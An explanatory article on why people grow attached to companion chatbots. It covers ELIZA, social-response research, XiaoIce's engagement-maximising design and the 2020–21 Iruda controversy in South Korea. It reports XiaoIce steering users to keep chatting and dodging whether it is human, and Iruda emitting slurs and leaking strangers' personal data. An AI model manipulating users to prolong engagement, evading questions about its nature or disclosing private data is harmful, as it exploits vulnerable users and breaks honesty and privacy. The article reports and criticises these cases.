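# Emotional attachment to companion chatbots and the case of Iruda in South Korea

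## What companion chatbots are and why people grow attached to them

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to mainly for an ongoing personal relationship, not to get tasks done. The user may treat it as a friend, a partner, a confidant or a fictional character. Some services offer everyone the same character, while others, known as character chat, let users talk and play out stories with many invented characters, often created by other users. Some people come to love these programs, and some rely on them in ways they later regret.

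In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, released Iruda (also written Lee Luda or Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a female college student. A persona is the fixed name, age, history and manner of speaking that designers give a chatbot. Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda within three weeks, and the dispute over it went to South Korea's privacy regulator and courts. Scatter Lab later brought Iruda back and now runs one of the country's most heavily used character-chat apps. The South Korean case is unusually complete because one company's history includes much of what people argue about in this field, from users' affection to where a chatbot's sentences come from. Much of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

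### ELIZA

The question of why people confide in programs is much older than Iruda. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* describes it as the first chatbot. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a distant computer, and the computer typed its answer on the same typewriter.

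Weizenbaum (1966) shows in *ELIZA* that the program's procedure was simple. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords, which can be ranked, and uses the highest-ranked one. It then tries that keyword's templates until one fits. A template for "you" followed later by "me" splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule drops the first piece and puts "hate" between "What makes you think I" and "you", producing "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't depend on the meaning of "hate", so it would work for any verb. When the program finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark such as "Please go on" or reworks something the user typed earlier.

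ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who largely reflects clients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can seem to know nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the background knowledge and insight that they credited to the program, and so kept their sense of being heard and understood. Weizenbaum added that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

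Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary had watched him build the program for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed storing people's conversations so that he could examine them, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people. These are anecdotes from a book that argues against handing human judgement to computers, and "delusional" seems the wrong word for the secretary, who wanted privacy with the program but had no false belief about it.

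### Two explanations

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, built a research programme on cases like hers. They claimed that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are human. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists some of the results: users returned a computer's politeness, applied expectations about gender to machines with gendered cues, and favoured a computer that the experimenters had put on their team. Users did this even though they denied that a computer deserved such treatment.

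The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to each other. People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them directly than when a third party asks. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and then praised its own teaching. The software never used the word "I" and showed no face. Participants then rated the session on 21 adjective scales, either at the same computer or at another one in a different room. Those who used the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who moved.

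Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution. They argued that for nearly all of human history, anything that talked or gave praise was a person, so the brain responds to those cues quickly and automatically, and has no separate response for machines. In a 2000 review, Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, could not account for the findings. They understood anthropomorphism as a conscious belief, and their participants did not hold it.

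The politeness effect did not appear when Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. ("CASA" stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the name Nass and colleagues gave their approach.) The new study had 132 people, where the original comparison had about 20, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that a computer that commented on your performance was strange in the early 1990s but ordinary by 2022. She also allows that participants may have assumed the two machines shared data over a network, and so were polite at both. A third possibility is that the original study, with ten people per group, overstated the effect.

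It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will respond socially to them because they are still new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer could. But if novelty drives the response, it should fade here too, and Heyselaar points to a study in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less intimate and less likable each time. *The User-In-Context Framework* also points out that the Stanford experiments mostly used single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules and kept nothing from one user to the next. These experiments can explain why a person says "thank you" to a program on the first evening, but they are less useful for explaining why the person is still talking to it in the third month.

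Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo gave a different account in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They took anthropomorphism itself as the thing to explain, and proposed three factors that raise or lower it. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) sets out the theory with its technical terms:

- "Elicited agent knowledge" is what a person already knows about humans. It comes to mind more readily when a thing looks, moves or speaks like one.
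- "Effectance motivation" is the need to understand, predict and control. When a thing behaves in ways that are hard to foresee, people explain it by intentions.
- "Sociality motivation" is the need for company. People who lack it are readier to find a social partner in something that is not a person.

A companion chatbot engages all three. It uses human language, its next reply is hard to guess, and it is there at any hour.

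The theories disagree about how much loneliness matters. Reeves and Nass held that all people respond socially to media, whatever their age or experience, so the machine's cues should matter much more than the user's loneliness. According to the three-factor theory, the lonelier of two people using the same program will see it as more like a person. If so, better company elsewhere should weaken the effect.

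Early tests supported the three-factor prediction. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonelier people anthropomorphised more, and that making people feel lonely in the laboratory had the same effect. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues found the correlation again among 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016). Participants who first wrote about someone close to them saw gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper, as less human than participants who wrote about an acquaintance did. But attachment anxiety (roughly, worry about being abandoned or insufficiently loved) predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study, *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*.

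Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) then ran the largest test, a preregistered survey of 885 Americans reported in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, and found weak to no support for the link. Chambers (2024), in the editor's assessment, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, treats the study as a failed replication and notes that other follow-ups had given mixed results, above all where experimenters tried to induce loneliness. The reviewer, John Protzko, worried that anthropomorphism scores in the new sample were low. If few people ascribe feelings to gadgets such as alarm clocks, there is little variation to correlate with loneliness. Even so, people in the same sample anthropomorphised gadgets more when they saw them as harder to control, which gave the need to predict more support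 than the need for company.

Another 2024 study, *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, found that the lonelier of its 217 adult participants did currently anthropomorphise more. But contrary to the theory, participants with more social ties also scored higher on anthropomorphism overall, mainly because of what they recalled from childhood.

Loneliness may matter somewhat, and anxiety about relationships may matter more, so this research gives little support to the common picture of the companion user as a lonely person who has mistaken a program for a friend. However, none of these studies used anything that talks back, and people can see a mind in a gadget without missing it when it is gone.

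### Parasocial bonds, attachment and dependence

Writers on chatbots often confuse three kinds of relationship that psychologists distinguish. One is the parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described it in 1956, in the early years of television, when viewers came to feel they knew hosts who had no idea they existed. The term only partly fits chatbots. Unlike a television host, a chatbot answers each user's messages, and it may use the person's name and bring up last week's job interview. Nobody else receives quite the same replies, whereas a fan knows that thousands of others hear the host's words.

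Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to another and is distressed by losing it. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the idea for infants and their caregivers, and later psychologists extended it to adult couples. Signs of attachment to a chatbot would include turning to it when upset, feeling calmer afterwards, and grieving if the company shut it down.

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort and find it hard to cut back, even when this reliance does harm or displaces other relationships. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review of research on social uses of AI, defines "dependency-like use" similarly, as persistent reliance that may displace human support or impair a person's autonomy, and does not assume a clinical diagnosis of addiction. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night but sees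 his friends as often as before may be attached to it without being dependent on it.

Researchers measure attachment and dependence mostly by questionnaire, and the attachment questionnaires come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Some measure a particular bond by asking how true statements such as "I turn to it first when something goes wrong" or "I would be upset if I could no longer talk to it" are for the respondent. Others measure a person's general style in close relationships. The standard example, the Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire of 1998, has people rate 36 statements from 1 to 7 and gives one score for anxiety about being abandoned and another for discomfort with closeness. Neither score measures attachment to a chatbot. The 2016 gadget study measured attachment anxiety as a general style, so its finding is about who is inclined to see a person in a machine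 and doesn't establish that anyone had bonded with one.

Researchers measure dependence with questionnaires about loss of control and harm, such as whether respondents have tried and failed to cut down, feel restless when the service is unavailable, or have neglected sleep, work or friends for it. They usually average the answers into a single score. Because distress at separation can count as a sign of both attachment and dependence, a user who is attached but has no other problems may get a raised dependence score. The items on failed attempts to stop and neglected friendships distinguish the two. The answers are all self-reported, and someone whose life has narrowed around a chatbot may not notice the change.

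### XiaoIce, a worked example

The main parts of a companion chatbot are a persona, some form of memory, a component that produces replies and, often, a way to send messages first. Microsoft's XiaoIce, which launched in China in May 2014, is the best documented of the large early systems because its designers published an account of how they built it and what they were trying to maximise. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) state that their goal was a companion with which users form long-term emotional connections. They counted 660 million "active" users in five countries by July 2018, but by "active" they meant subscribed.

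To choose XiaoIce's persona, its designers labelled millions of users by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or improper requests. They found that most of the "desired" users were young women, and settled on an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate, and has a sense of humour. In a sample conversation in their paper, a user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it replies that he will know after they have chatted more. When he says it is a chatbot, it answers "So what?" and promises not to be indifferent to him. The designers insist in the same paper that nobody should ever be confused about whether they are talking to a machine.

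The software had a short-term and a long-term memory. The short-term memory started each session empty and stored the current conversation, along with labels for its topics and emotions. The long-term memory was a profile of the user, with facts such as age, occupation and interests. The software used both to choose replies and suggest new topics, which can make a program seem to know someone.

XiaoIce combined two techniques to produce its replies. A retrieval model searched a database of stored replies and fetched up to 400 candidates for each new message. The database held pairs of messages and replies from social networks and public forums, and later more than 30 billion pairs from XiaoIce's own conversations with users. A generative model composed replies word by word, so it could respond on subjects the database did not cover. A ranking program then scored the candidates, and the system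 picked one at random from those above a threshold.

In a test on about 4,000 conversations, human judges scored each reply 0, 1 or 2. Replies retrieved from the message database averaged 0.87, those from the generative model 0.40, and those from the two combined 1.09. About 70 per cent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. Generative models have since overtaken retrieval, and current companions run mainly on generative models that developers adjust towards the replies people prefer. Retrieval also has a weakness that matters for Iruda, because it can repeat a real person's message to a user word for word. Zhou and colleagues say they removed personal information before storing anything.

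Messages that the bot sends first are a small part of the paper. In one sample chat, XiaoIce offers to tell the user as soon as a singer announces a concert. Rinna, the Japanese version, sent shop coupons when it detected a need in conversation, and people used them at a much higher rate than coupons from ordinary advertising. Later companion apps went further by sending notifications in the character's voice to users who had been away.

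To judge all this the designers needed a number. A program that books tickets succeeds when the customer has a ticket, but friendly conversation has no such end point. They proposed conversation turns per session, or CPS: the average number of turns that the chatbot and the user exchange in one sitting. If there are N sessions and session i lasts tᵢ turns, then

CPS = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N.

In theory, they treated conversation as a series of decisions, each rewarded according to the user's response, and aimed for the highest expected CPS. In practice, they did much of the optimising by trial and error. They released a feature to some users, compared CPS and the number of active users with and without it, and kept the features that worked.

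Conversations with the first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 turns. The average had risen to 23 by the fourth version, in August 2016, and was still 23 in July 2018. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 1 to 3 turns for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between humans, a figure from their own user study. They present the comparison with humans as a success, which is strange because a higher average only means longer chats. Friends may stop after nine messages because they are meeting for dinner.

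CPS rises when conversations last longer, and parts of XiaoIce were designed to prolong them. The people who graded training examples for the ranking program gave a 0 to replies likely to end the conversation and a 2 to warm replies likely to drive it forward. When a user had a stomach ache, asking whether they had been drinking hot water earned a 1, while inviting them to come and talk as a distraction earned a 2. Another component changed the subject when the user showed signs of boredom, such as replying "OK" or "I see". In the designers' example, a user says he is going to bed, and XiaoIce draws him back in by talking about a song. In a month-long trial, this component raised the average for general chat by half a turn.

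The designers saw some of the danger in relying on CPS. They averaged it over one to six months, because a bot can lengthen one chat with empty questions but lose the user soon after. They also kept adding practical skills that shorten conversations, because they believed usefulness builds trust. They never relied on CPS alone. In a trial on the social network Weibo, a module for recognising users' emotions left CPS unchanged, while the number of active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

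It is harder to tell from the paper whether people became attached. Its main evidence is one user over about two months. He begins by testing what the program can do, talks about comics within two weeks, and asks it about girls after four. After seven weeks he is talking to it almost every day, and two weeks later it is his preferred choice whenever he needs someone to talk to. That last step looks like attachment, but this is a single case, picked by the people who built the product. It also contrasts with the falling ratings in the three-week study that Heyselaar cites. Both results may well be right, because an average over sessions would not show it if most people lost interest while a minority stayed and grew closer.

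The logs also contained a text conversation of 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. Zhou and colleagues report it as a record in the same passage where they mention setting a 30-minute limit on each session to protect users' health. They worried that a personality too perfect to exist in any human could leave people addicted. They also asked whether a user should stay in control if she was harming herself by cutting herself off from everyone but XiaoIce, and answered that the system could step in when it detected harm. CPS, the average number of conversation turns per session, could not have detected that harm, because long sessions raise it equally whether the user is isolated or contented.

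## Iruda's first release, December 2020 to January 2021

XiaoIce's designers started with replies from social networks and public forums, while Scatter Lab had billions of private messages, mostly between young couples. The company was founded in 2011 and had built several apps that analysed people's texts. One, Science of Love, came out in 2016. Its users exported a chat from KakaoTalk, the messaging app that over 90 per cent of South Koreans use, and paid about $4.50 to learn whether the other person had feelings for them. According to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, the app judged this from signals such as how quickly people replied, how often each texted first, and which phrases and emoticons they used.

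Scatter Lab built Iruda from these chats, hoping it would be everyone's first AI friend. Its persona was a 20-year-old with an Instagram page, and pictures showed a slim young woman in a crop top and baggy jeans. Before the release, the company ran a six-month pilot with some 2,000 people. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, later told Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company had picked out violent and prejudiced words from the pilot conversations and barred Iruda from using them.

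### Nineteen days

Scatter Lab released Iruda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. By early January, 320,000 people had used it and about 210,000 were using it daily, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*. Teenagers made up 85 per cent of users and people in their twenties 12 per cent. The same report gives a total of 70 million "conversations", which probably means single messages, since the total is about 220 per user in roughly two weeks.

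The first controversy began within a week, when someone posted on Arca.live, a forum with mostly male users, about sexualising Iruda on 30 December. Guides to drawing it into sexual talk followed, with screenshots as proof. Scatter Lab kept the service running. On 8 January its chief executive answered questions on the company's blog, as reported in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). He said he had expected the abuse because people had treated the company's earlier services the same way. He added that a keyword filter could not stop every improper conversation, so the company would use the hostile messages as training material and apply the first results by the end of March.

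Screenshots of discriminatory remarks by Iruda were also spreading. When a user asked about lesbians, Iruda answered that it hated them and found them creepy. Lee's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (2021) reported that it called disabled people "wrong" and the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transport "disgusting". The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) adds that Iruda used a racial slur for Black people and said it hated trans people.

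Over the weekend of 9 and 10 January, the complaints spread to privacy. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reports that Iruda's answers had included the names, addresses and bank account numbers of app users. People who had paid Science of Love for dating advice suspected that strangers were reading about their love lives. Scatter Lab apologised for failing to tell them specifically that it would use their chats in a new service, and offered to delete the data of anyone who objected. It insisted that it had anonymised everything. By then opponents had started a hashtag campaign to shut Iruda down.

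On Monday 11 January, the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, a non-governmental group, asked Scatter Lab to suspend Iruda and improve it before releasing it again. The company suspended it that day, 19 days after its release. It apologised for the chatbot's discriminatory remarks and promised to bring the service back once it had fixed the weaknesses. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021), published that Wednesday, dates the suspension to the Monday, though some accounts give 12 January. Yonhap also gives the usual figure of more than 750,000 users, while Scatter Lab's chief executive later said 820,000.

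The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, announced an investigation on the Monday and opened it the next day. On that Tuesday, an angry user of Science of Love also petitioned the president's office to make Scatter Lab destroy its data and shut down the service permanently. On Friday 15 January, the company said it would discard both the database and the trained model after the investigation and build a new chatbot from scratch, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021). A fine and lawsuits followed, and Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in late 2022.

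Accounts differ on why Scatter Lab took Iruda offline. Kim and Kim (2021), in *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, give the chatbot's hate speech as the main reason, which fits the company's statement that day. Oh points out that the company did not act during the first two scandals, only after the privacy complaints arrived. Because the last two scandals broke within days of each other, it may be impossible to separate their effects on the decision. Kim and Kim found from news reports and comments that the public was most concerned about how the company had collected its data.

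### How Iruda chose its replies

Iruda did not compose its sentences. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, a privacy think tank's summary of what the PIPC found, gives the main figures, and Oh adds a detail from Scatter Lab's own later account. Put together, the procedure was this:

1. Scatter Lab took about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users of Science of Love and an older app, Text At, and trained a model on them. (Press reports rounded this to 10 billion.) From so many exchanges a model can learn which replies tend to follow which messages.
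2. The company set up a separate database of replies, with about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written. It filtered out material that didn't suit a female student, such as talk of military service or office work.
3. When a user typed something, the model selected one of the stored messages as a fitting answer, and Iruda sent it.

This is a retrieval model, like the older half of XiaoIce. When a user writes that he is about to leave work, the model finds a fitting reply in its database, where thousands of women have probably answered similar messages from boyfriends or friends. One user who wrote this got a reply full of praise for getting through the day, including the words "Even if no one cares about your sadness, I'm always here for you." The user posted a screenshot on a fan forum, with a title saying they had never heard these words before. *Assessing How Users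 Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reprints the exchange in translation.

Such lines sounded like a friend's because a person had written them, usually to someone she was close to, in the slang and abbreviations that young Koreans use on their phones. The warmth in them was real, although she had meant it for that person. Users read them in a messaging app, where messages from actual friends also arrive. One user became suspicious enough to question Iruda as if one of its developers were typing. The service also kept an "intimacy level" for each user, which rose as the conversation became closer.

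Retrieval was much worse at facts. When someone asked who the president of South Korea was, Iruda replied that it had no idea. A reply could also fit the conversation without being true. A screenshot in *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) shows Iruda calling a user a dummy for forgetting which university it attends, and the user protesting that Iruda had never told them. Friends send each other messages like that, and the model had apparently retrieved one that suited the moment.

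The hostile remarks probably have a similar explanation. Some newspapers reported that Iruda had picked up its prejudices from users, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay had done on Twitter in 2016 before Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Scatter Lab's chief executive denied this, saying that users' conversations did not go straight into the system. Oh accepts this but argues that it counts against the company, because if Iruda drew on a fixed database, the ugly replies were probably there on the first day. Oh also finds it hard to believe that couples' chats are full of hatred of gay people, and notes that Scatter Lab never showed the public what the data contained. But a small proportion of hateful messages would be enough. If one stored message in 100,000 were hateful, the database would hold 1,000 such messages, and a model that selects the best-fitting reply would find them when a user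 raised the subject.

The design also led to leaks of personal details. If a woman had texted her address to her boyfriend, and nobody removed it before the message went into the database, Iruda could send it to a stranger who asked where to have fried chicken delivered. Cho and colleagues saw cases where Iruda answered an everyday question like this with private information that the user had not been looking for.

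Accounts conflict on how well Scatter Lab had cleaned the messages. The company told reporters that its algorithms had erased real names but had missed some, depending on the context. That is plausible because many Korean names are also ordinary words. Iruda, for example, is the verb "to achieve". In August 2021 the chief executive said the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database, and that 19 of about 20 disputed screenshots had been either manipulated or pixelated. The PIPC, however, concluded that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion training messages. According to a 2021 note by the law firm Shin & Kim, the PIPC also found that the company had not pseudonymised the messages in the reply database, that is, processed them so that identifying a person would require additional information.

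The PIPC's account deserves more weight because it had investigated, while the chief executive had a product to relaunch. He may still be right that some of the screenshots were fakes, and it is unclear how many real details reached strangers. On 15 January, Scatter Lab also argued that its database could not expose anyone because it consisted of separate sentences. Splitting up a conversation makes it harder to tell who is speaking, but it doesn't protect someone whose full name and bank account number appear in a single message.

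### What users posted

In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) used posts from the "Lee Luda Gallery", a fan forum on the South Korean site DC Inside, to study how people talked to Iruda. They collected posts from 1 to 8 January 2021, stopping when trolls began to flood in. Each post had a title and a screenshot of a chat. They removed duplicates, suspected fakes and posts with several screenshots, which left 639. Three researchers sorted each post by type of conversation, based mainly on what the user had typed, and then by whether the user was testing Iruda and for what, using the title as well.

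Sorting of this kind is only worth something if the sorters agree, and some agreement happens by luck. Cho and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often pairs of annotators chose the same label, and Pₑ is how often they would have done so by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators scored 0.648 for the type of conversation and 0.604 for its purpose, which the researchers call moderate. When Choi and colleagues reused the material for RICoTA, a dataset for testing language models, they dropped 30 dialogues on which the annotators had never agreed. The table shows the types of the remaining 609 dialogues, but its agreement figures are for the original 639.

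| Type of conversation | Dialogues | Share | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly everyday talk | 171 | 28.1% | 0.609 |
| Other | 163 | 26.8% | 0.475 |
| Sexual harassment or perversion | 84 | 13.8% | 0.808 |
| Talk between partners | 80 | 13.1% | 0.763 |
| Hate speech or social issues | 59 | 9.7% | 0.561 |
| Ice-breaking | 52 | 8.5% | 0.827 |

Friendly and romantic talk together make up 41 per cent, while harassment, hate speech and social controversy make up 23 per cent. This is a gentler picture than the newspapers gave, but both figures need some care. The annotators counted any lewd message from the user as harassment or perversion, even in an otherwise affectionate chat, because Iruda's replies often read as if it were enjoying the talk and so didn't show what was unwelcome. Some of those 84 dialogues may be closer to erotic role-play than to abuse. The annotators also put questions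 about politics in the same category as insults to minorities.

Of the 609 dialogues, 300 (49 per cent) showed no sign that the user was testing Iruda. Another 109 (18 per cent) were technical tests, for instance of whether Iruda could handle typing errors or remember what someone had said. In 70 (11 per cent) the user wanted to see how it would react to a social issue, and in 51 (8 per cent) to hate speech or harassment. In 59 (10 per cent) the user was playing a dating game or trying to make Iruda submissive, and in 20 (3 per cent) trying to get private information. The annotators chose "no test" when they saw no clue to another purpose, so the share of sincere conversations is probably lower than 49 per cent.

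The study of self-disclosure and authenticity, which used the same 639 posts, gives more reason for doubt. Cho and colleagues found no self-disclosure, the sharing of private facts or feelings about oneself, in 54 per cent of the dialogues, and found positive feelings or opinions in 23 per cent. They also compared the user's tone in the chat with the tone of the post's title. The user was warm in both in 49 posts, but in 104 the user was sweet to Iruda and then mocked it or boasted to the forum, which the researchers call "double-faced". One user promised to stay with Iruda while it cried, and posted the exchange under a crude joke. In more than half of the posts, the annotators could not tell whether the user was sincere.

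Affectionate messages in a chat log are therefore weak evidence of attachment. The forum titles are weak evidence too, because a teenager who has grown fond of a chatbot has good reason to joke about it in front of strangers. Agreement on these judgements was lower, at 0.534 overall and 0.452 for the double-faced posts.

These findings can't be generalized to all of Iruda's users. Iruda had more than 750,000 users, and the 609 dialogues came from a single week on one fan forum. People chose which screenshots to post, and they probably favored funny, shocking or touching chats over dull ones. Someone who talked to Iruda quietly every night had little reason to post. The sample may also understate abuse, because it excludes Arca.live, where the first sexual post appeared, and ends as the trolls arrived. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they had no contact with the posters and could not ask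 them what they had meant.

Users showed clearer signs of attachment when Iruda went offline. On its last day, Iruda told one user how grateful it was, and the user replied that it gave them courage and that they would wait. Others later wrote to Scatter Lab. One said that Iruda had wished them a happy birthday when their parents had not, and asked what they should do without it. In June 2021, on the character's birthday, its Facebook page drew 30,000 likes and 10,000 comments. The messages show clear distress, but Scatter Lab chose which letters to quote, first in an interview about Iruda's comeback and then at the start of its ethics guidelines. Nobody knows how many of Iruda's 750,000 users felt similar distress.

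### Can anyone harass a chatbot?

Members of Arca.live argued about whether harassing a chatbot could be a legal or ethical matter, according to Oh's summary of a 2022 study by Sohn. Some said that Iruda was an algorithm with no life of its own, so the law had nobody to protect. Others replied that a chatbot with some degree of intelligence deserved the same dignity as a person. The sceptics had the stronger argument in Iruda's case, because there is very little reason to think that a program that picks stored messages by how well they fit can suffer.

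A stronger argument against the abuse of Iruda concerns harm to people. Oh compares the abuse to two crimes that had horrified the country. Sora.net was a website where people shared sexual images of women without their consent, and in the "Nth Room" case men used the messaging app Telegram to blackmail women and girls and trade videos of their abuse. In Oh's view, guides to making Iruda a "sex slave" flourished in the same male-dominated online communities, and Scatter Lab's slow response showed how little the industry cared. Oh also draws on *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 United Nations report about voice assistants with female voices. Its title is what Apple's Siri used to reply to a sexist insult, and the report raises the concern that such meek answers make harassment look normal. Iruda's answers were often more compliant, and most of its users were teenagers.

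This argument has the advantage of not requiring a chatbot to have feelings. It does require that what people do to a chatbot affects how they treat women, or at least what they think is acceptable, and the forum studies cannot show that because they did not follow anyone over time. Research on why people abuse chatbots was also thin. In 2021 Namkee Park and colleagues used a questionnaire to study offensive language toward chatbots, looking at people's ethical outlook, their social competence and how human the chatbot seemed. Cho and colleagues cite that study to support the point that people do not necessarily treat a chatbot better when it has a humanlike manner. This is in tension with the work of Reeves and Nass, whose participants were polite even to a desktop computer, although a questionnaire depends on people admitting what they typed.

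Iruda's design also caused a harm that is easier to identify. The replies that users elicited and shared were messages real women had written, many of them to lovers. Those women never agreed to have their words used in a stranger's sexual fantasy, even if nobody could trace the words back to them.

### What a young female persona invites

Lee Jae-woong, an entrepreneur who had run the car-sharing company Socar, asked why Scatter Lab had made Iruda a 20-year-old woman. He wrote on Facebook that women of that age were easy targets for sexual harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had kept this in mind would have chosen a different age and gender.

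The company gave several reasons for making Iruda female. In January its chief executive said that it was planning both male and female chatbots and that the female one was ready first. He also thought the choice mattered little, because people swear at and harass chatbots of either gender. Choi Yeji, who was in charge of the product, later said in a broadcast interview that most of the development team were women, who felt they would be better at creating a female character. She also said that the intended users were teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Her account is a reasonable reply to the charge that men had designed Iruda for harassment. XiaoIce's designers had chosen a teenage girl for a similar reason.

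Oh is unconvinced and points out that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men. Oh's better argument concerns the data. Iruda's manner came from messages that young women had sent to people they were dating or hoped to date, and the company had filtered out anything that did not suit a female student. A new name and picture would not have changed that manner. A program trained on flirtatious messages will tend to flirt with any user, whether or not the user wants it to.

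Oh leaves open whether users would have treated a male Iruda better. The chief executive claimed that gender makes no great difference, based on his experience with earlier products, but he published no figures. Scatter Lab could easily have tested this during the pilot by giving half of the 2,000 people a male character.

### Users or maker

Lee Jae-woong mainly blamed Scatter Lab for releasing a service that fell short of what society expects, rather than the people who exploited it. Jeon Chang-bae, who chaired the AI ethics association, agreed that the company was fundamentally responsible, because deep learning gives unpredictable results and the company should have run enough simulations and trials before the release. He also wanted schools to teach children what misuse of technology can do. In Daum News' *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (2021), an elementary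 school teacher in Seoul put more of the blame on homes and classrooms.

The best defence of Scatter Lab is that it tested Iruda for six months, and that no pilot can foresee what a crowd will try. Its list of forbidden words came from 2,000 people, but about 800,000 then used the chatbot. Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, argued that Iruda was not to blame for reflecting the prejudices of a generation, and feared that the government would respond with irrelevant rules that would stifle a young industry. Scatter Lab's chief executive compared Iruda to a child who had not yet learned what was rude. Oh objects that this comparison spreads the responsibility over everyone who talked to the program. It was also misleading, because Iruda was not learning from those conversations as a child would.

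Scatter Lab's share of the blame depends on the complaint. The leaks were its fault alone, because users had no part in putting names and addresses into the database. The hostile remarks were mostly its fault too. Some users goaded Iruda into them, but Cho and colleagues also found conversations in which it raised offensive material first, astonishing people who had not been testing it. The case for blaming users is strongest for the sexual abuse, since they decided what to type and then showed it off. Scatter Lab still shares the blame, because it had predicted the behaviour, released the product to an audience made up largely of teenagers, and left it running for 12 days after the first post on Arca.live.

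The government drew up its first ethical standards for AI in December 2020, the month Iruda was released, but the official investigation that followed was about personal data. Three days after Iruda was suspended, Chae (2021), in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, had found no report of any authority investigating what Iruda had said.

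## What Korean regulators and courts decided about Iruda

On 28 April 2021, about 100 days after it began investigating, the PIPC ruled that Scatter Lab had broken South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) in eight ways. It ordered the company to correct the violations and pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. This was the country's first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data, according to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) call this the first Korean case to raise whether training an AI on personal data goes beyond the purpose for which a company collected it.

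In January, Scatter Lab had maintained that the way it obtained consent raised "no legal issue", Asia Economy reported. The PIPC consulted industry, lawyers, academics and civic groups, and its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed.

### The eight violations

Five of the violations Jo lists concerned Text At and Science of Love, the two older apps that had supplied the messages. Two concerned Iruda, and one concerned GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

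| Service | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to inform users clearly and obtain their clear consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Kept the data of people who had closed their accounts |
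| Text At and Science of Love | Neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Iruda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Iruda | Used KakaoTalk messages to train and run the chatbot, beyond the purpose for which it had collected them |
| GitHub | Published pseudonymised messages containing details that could identify people |

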